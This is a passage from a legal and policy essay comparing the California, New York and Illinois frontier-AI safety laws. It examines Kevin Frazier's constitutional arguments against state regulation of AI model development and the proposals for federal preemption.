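Frazier was right that other states would pass similar laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modeled on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling.

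New York's legislature, however, had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so California did not start the New York effort. The version passed in June was tougher and would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models. CSIS found that the final text dropped this ban and adopted SB 53's thresholds for computation and revenue. California's example therefore made New York's law milder and the two laws more alike, which is close to the opposite of what Frazier feared.

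The three laws now compare as follows, on the account given by CSIS and by Arnold and Llerena.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a critical safety incident | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Mandatory outside audit | No | No | Yes |
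| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |

A developer can deal with most of these differences by following the strictest rule everywhere. If it reports every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when lives are at risk, it meets all three deadlines. The Illinois audit is an additional duty, but it does not conflict with the other two laws. Wiener had told Frazier and Rozenshtein that 50 different sets of rules would not be ideal and that states should work together for consistency, which they have largely done so far.

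Uniformity also has a drawback, because later laws can repeat a gap in the first. All three states define a critical safety incident in the same words, so Arnold and Llerena doubted that any of them required the Hugging Face hack to be reported.

The laws may soon diverge, starting with California's. Newsom has signed bills on independent AI audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). One creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors and another creates a registry for anyone who audits AI, but neither requires developers to be audited (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In September 2026 Newsom also ordered state agencies to make recommendations on mandatory verification, shutdown switches and wider incident reporting. Adopting those measures would bring back parts of SB 1047 and move California's law away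 from New York's.

### Who pays

Supporters of the state laws reply that even widely differing laws would cost little. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search engine DuckDuckGo, notes in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that SB 53 applies to a small number of firms, some of them among the best-funded in the world. He concedes that following rules in several states has real costs, but calls them "a rounding error" for these companies. He knows of no systematic evidence that state AI laws have slowed innovation, and thinks several legislatures will find ideas that a single one would miss.

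Weinberg gives no figures for compliance costs, and Frazier gives none for the chilling effect. The size of the firms supports Weinberg's position. For any company that SB 53's penalty section covers, the maximum fine for a violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, which also makes it cheap to break the law. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, now also supports this kind of transparency law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

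Much of the evidence is not yet available because New York's law takes effect only in January 2027. Frazier's concern would also be stronger if a later copy covered companies without large revenues. CSIS reports that a bill pending in Michigan would do this. It has no revenue test, and would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computation for a model and at least $100 million across its models in the past year. A well-funded startup with no sales could meet both conditions and would then have to pay for an outside audit.

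## The argument that states may not govern how frontier models are built

If differing state laws were Frazier's only worry, the states could answer it by copying one another. His constitutional objection would apply even to a single, well-drafted state law. He set it out before a House subcommittee on September 18, 2025, eleven days before Newsom signed SB 53. His written testimony, *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), has three steps:

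1. The federal government alone is responsible for matters that affect the country's security and economic stability. Frontier AI is such a matter because, for example, it makes bioweapons easier to build. If Congress does nothing, its silence does not hand the matter to the states.
2. A state's authority ends at its border. The states are equals, so California's huge market gives it no more right than Delaware has to shape lives elsewhere.
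3. Government rests on consent, so people should not live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote for.

He drew "a clear rule of decision" from these steps, under which the development of frontier models belongs to the federal government and states may regulate how people use the models within their borders. He would let states police deceptive practices, set standards for the AI they buy and require disclosures "in particular contexts".

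The argument relies more on history than on case law. Under the Articles of Confederation, states obstructed one another's trade, and New York charged fees on ships passing through its waters. This explains why the Constitution gave Congress power over interstate commerce, but it does not show that Congress alone holds that power. Frazier conceded in a 2025 conversation, a16z's *Who Regulates AI?*, that whether the power is exclusive is "a very tricky question". (a16z is Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and supported a federal ban on many state AI laws.)

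The Supreme Court took a middle position in *Cooley v. Board of Wardens* (1852), reserving for Congress only subjects that need a single national rule. Frazier therefore has to show that AI development needs such a rule, and he bases his argument on how labs train their models.

### One training run for everyone

A lab trains a leading model once and offers it everywhere. Frazier told the subcommittee that labs cannot afford fifty training runs, since each can last months and takes enormous amounts of data and computation. In a version for the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, he added that building even two models, one for the Bay Area and one for everyone else, would be "a billion dollar undertaking". A California law that changes how a lab trains its model would therefore also affect the model that Texans get.

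The premise about cost is sound. A lab could satisfy several states with one training run by following the strictest rules, but that doesn't answer Frazier's argument, because the strictest state would then be deciding for everyone.

The premise is too narrow for his argument, though. It applies to rules that alter the trained model, and many safety rules don't. Developers also shape a model's behavior after the main training run, through cheaper fine-tuning and filters, and they can withhold a product from one market, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept its multimodal Llama models out of the European Union.

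Frazier told a16z that letting California regulate AI development would be like letting it redesign the engine of every American car, whereas states can properly set speed limits and license drivers. The comparison is awkward for him because California has set its own exhaust standards for decades, affecting cars sold nationwide. Congress barred states from setting such standards but allowed California to seek waivers. For AI development, Frazier wants courts to limit state authority even if Congress doesn't.

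### Pigs and trains

The most important recent precedent is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in pens too small to turn around in, and from the offspring of those pigs. The state produces very little pork, so nearly all the cost of compliance fell on farmers elsewhere. The pork producers who challenged the law conceded that it did not favor California farmers. They asked the Supreme Court to hold that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce outside the state.

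All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Court that "many (maybe most) state laws" have such effects. He read the older cases, including *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), as being about states that favored their own businesses. In *Baldwin*, New York had tried to protect its dairy farmers from cheap Vermont milk. Frazier's testimony cites *Baldwin* for the claim that a state's power ends at its border, but after *Ross*, *Baldwin* offers little support for the idea that out-of-state effects alone make a law unconstitutional.

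Five days after the hearing, Frazier wrote in a Lawfare article, *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (2025), that *Ross* "turned on facts not applicable to AI". Farmers can separate the pigs they mean to sell in California from the rest, but a lab cannot split a training run that way.

That difference is real, but the Court's rejection of the producers' rule didn't depend on it. The producers had alleged that separation was impractical because cuts from one pig are sold in many states. The case had not reached trial, so the justices had to accept that allegation as true, and they still ruled against the producers.

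The ability to separate pigs mattered more to the producers' second claim, which relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under *Pike*, a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Four justices in *Ross* saw no substantial burden, partly because farmers could separate their pigs or leave the California market. The other five thought the producers had plausibly alleged one. But one of the five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, still voted to reject the claim because she thought courts had no way to weigh the burden against the law's moral benefits. A lab that had to change its only training run would have a stronger claim of burden than the farmers did. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, told Frazier that the firm relied on the *Pike* test, which looks like a better argument than Frazier's own.

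An older case also supports Frazier's argument better than those he cited in his testimony. In *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945), the Court struck down Arizona's limit on the length of trains, even though it applied equally to everyone. Railroads had to break up long trains near the border or run short ones across several states. Similarly, a company can't cheaply repeat a training run for each state. But this line of cases is about transport, and a court would have to extend it to AI models.

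In the a16z conversation, Frazier put most weight on the Guarantee Clause, which promises a republican form of government. He noted that he and Perault had no vote on what Newsom signs. Frazier described the promise as one made to every resident, but the clause guarantees it to "every State", and the Supreme Court has generally refused to decide claims under it. Frazier anticipated that courts might call the dispute too political for them. He replied that James Madison had wanted Congress to be able to veto any state law, and that the founders gave the job of policing such laws to the courts instead. This is a good reason for courts to hear such cases, but it doesn't establish how much spillover into other states is too much.

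### SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047 fits Frazier's argument fairly well. Its duties began before training, and its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models was not limited to California. A lab could not have avoided the bill by releasing its model only in Texas, whereas a farmer could still sell pork there that didn't meet California's pork rules.

Even so, most of the bill's duties, such as audits, security and written protocols, would not have changed the trained model. California could also have replied that it was regulating companies based in San Francisco and Silicon Valley, which a state may do even when their products are used everywhere. Frazier answers in the Lawfare article that training uses data and computers from around the country.

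The training-run argument barely applies to SB 53. A lab can train one model and publish a different document about it in each state, and the framework it must follow is one it writes itself.

It is less clear whether Frazier's exception for disclosures "in particular contexts" covers SB 53. He seems to have meant disclosures where people use AI, since his example to a16z was information a business gives its customers. SB 53's reports are mostly about development and cover risks from models that only the lab's own staff use. His testimony therefore isn't an endorsement of the law, though his main reason for keeping states out of development isn't an objection to it. In the Lawfare article, he praised SB 53 for requiring regular reviews of its definitions.

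SB 53's weak point is that its definition of a frontier developer requires no connection to California, a problem Perault noticed in several of the state's bills. A lab with no staff, customers or computers in California would have a strong objection, because the Court in *Ross* did not approve of states regulating outsiders' dealings with one another. A court would probably avoid the problem by reading the law to require a connection to California, which the leading American labs all have.

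A developer can follow a federal rule in place of SB 53 only for incident reporting, and if it chooses this option, breaking the federal rule also violates California law. If Congress passed its own transparency law without preempting California's, developers would have to follow both.

### Frazier's later case against SB 53

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. That month, according to Texas Law's *Faculty in the Media*, Frazier said that companies lack the resources to tailor their products to every state, so a state's rules on training, evaluation and deployment in effect set the standard for everyone. This argument is broader than the one in his testimony, which left states free to set deployment rules for local concerns.

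He criticized SB 53 directly in January 2026, in the Law & Liberty essay *Artificial Intelligence in the States* (2026), written with Antoine Langrée, a student of law and transatlantic affairs. They used quarantine as their model of a valid state health measure because it applies only to people in or entering the area and directly reduces a danger to residents. They found that state laws on AI in hiring mostly met this standard, but called SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act "particularly open to challenge" (FEE reprint, *Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, 2026). They argued that both laws regulate labs before a model reaches the state, and that the protection for residents is "diffuse at best".

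This test is stricter than the one in *Ross*, where the Supreme Court upheld California's pork law even though it mainly protected pigs in other states. SB 53 aims to prevent disasters that could kill Californians, even if it protects everyone else just as much. The First Amendment objection that Rozenshtein raised is probably a greater threat to SB 53, because the law consists largely of disclosure duties.

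In February 2026, Frazier and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted that many state AI laws would "run afoul of constitutional principles". They argued in R Street's *Congress should lead on AI policy, not the states* that AI involves interstate commerce and speech much more than earlier technologies that states helped to regulate.

### Wiener and Rozenshtein reply

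In the October 2025 podcast with Wiener, Frazier noted that some sponsors of such bills openly hoped to change how AI labs behave nationwide. He added that on reproductive health, where Wiener had also legislated, there had been strong resistance to states applying their laws to people elsewhere, and he asked how Wiener could reconcile the two.

Wiener saw a "huge difference" between imprisoning someone from another state for helping with an abortion and setting rules for companies that do business in California. He also said that imprisoning such a person is bad and preventing a chemical attack is good.

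Wiener's point about doing business is a legal distinction, and it fits *Ross*, where companies that wanted to sell in California had to accept its rules. But the distinction is less clear than he suggested, since a Texas prosecutor could argue that a California doctor who mails abortion pills to Texas is doing business there. His other point only reflects which laws he likes, so a state with different values could use it just as easily.

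Frazier then asked whether any stage of AI, from training to use, should belong exclusively to Congress. Wiener did not name one. As in 2024, he said that Congress could override the states but had not done so. Asked in effect whether states might lack power even when Congress is silent, he said "maybe", then returned to the states' broad authority to protect their residents.

Rozenshtein, who has since taken a job at Anthropic, saw no legal bar to SB 53. He doubted that the dormant Commerce Clause limits such laws, and said that he and Frazier had disagreed about this. On policy he was much closer to Frazier. He thought states should regulate data centers and the use of AI in hiring or renting, but suggested that how labs build frontier models is a matter for Congress because it affects Minnesotans as much as Californians.

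Rozenshtein's position is easier to defend than Frazier's. The national effects of AI development are a good reason for Congress to act, and one can accept this without accepting a constitutional rule that the Court declined to adopt in *Ross*.

### Preemption by Congress

Congress could settle most of the dispute by preempting state laws, and Frazier drafted a bill to do so, the UNITE-AI Act, which he published in the Lawfare article. For three years, it would block state laws on the training and release of AI models. States could seek waivers and would keep their power over local uses. The draft specifically targets mandatory safety testing and liability for model development, so it would have blocked most of SB 1047. Its ban on "any law, regulation, or requirement governing AI innovation" could also cover SB 53's frameworks.

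The draft's three-year limit is hard to reconcile with his testimony. If states may not regulate frontier development even when the federal government has not acted, their laws should remain invalid after the ban expires. The draft makes more sense as a policy choice than as a statement of what the Constitution already requires.

Frazier had argued for preemption earlier in 2025, in a Lawfare article with Thierer, while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Eight state legislators and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in a letter, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, on New York State Senator Kristen Gonzalez's website. They argued that state rules would not decide the race with China, because the two countries were building similar models and any lead would be short. They also complained that Frazier and Thierer ignored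 states' rights, and they compared AI with abortion and gun control.

Their best point was that Frazier and Thierer offered a false choice between one federal law and a patchwork of state laws, when the alternative to state law was almost no law. The same applies to SB 53, because no comprehensive federal law would replace it if a court struck it down. Their constitutional argument was weaker. They thought the ban probably violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government, but Congress has broad power to override state laws on interstate commerce. Frazier's testimony a few months later discussed states' rights at length.

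The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI agrees with Frazier that frontier development is largely interstate commerce and that, in an ideal world, the federal government would be its main regulator. But in *AI Federalism* (2025) he argues that Congress should preempt state laws only to the extent that it replaces them with federal ones. For example, a federal law on transparency and whistleblowers could displace the matching parts of SB 53, but not state rules on self-driving cars.

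Bullock draws on the history of airline and electricity regulation. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it preempted state laws on rates, routes and services but left states in charge of matters such as airport zoning. Authority over electricity shifted between the states and the federal government over decades. The electricity history partly supports Frazier's argument, because courts struck down state rules on interstate electricity sales before Congress acted in 1935. Bullock mainly worries that lawmakers cannot know in advance which state rules will prove harmful. He thinks even three years of preemption may be too long for AI and suggests two.

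Congress has since moved closer to the trade he describes. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would ban state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The audit requirement would go further than SB 53.

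*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on a debate in Washington. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law when the report appeared on December 2, 2026. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposed preempting state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". But much like Frazier, he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. He would keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety for the states. Because Congress has not acted, Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

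Congress has therefore not preempted SB 53, and the executive order cannot repeal it. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a state may regulate the training of AI models, so a lower court hearing a challenge to SB 53 would have to start from *Ross*.
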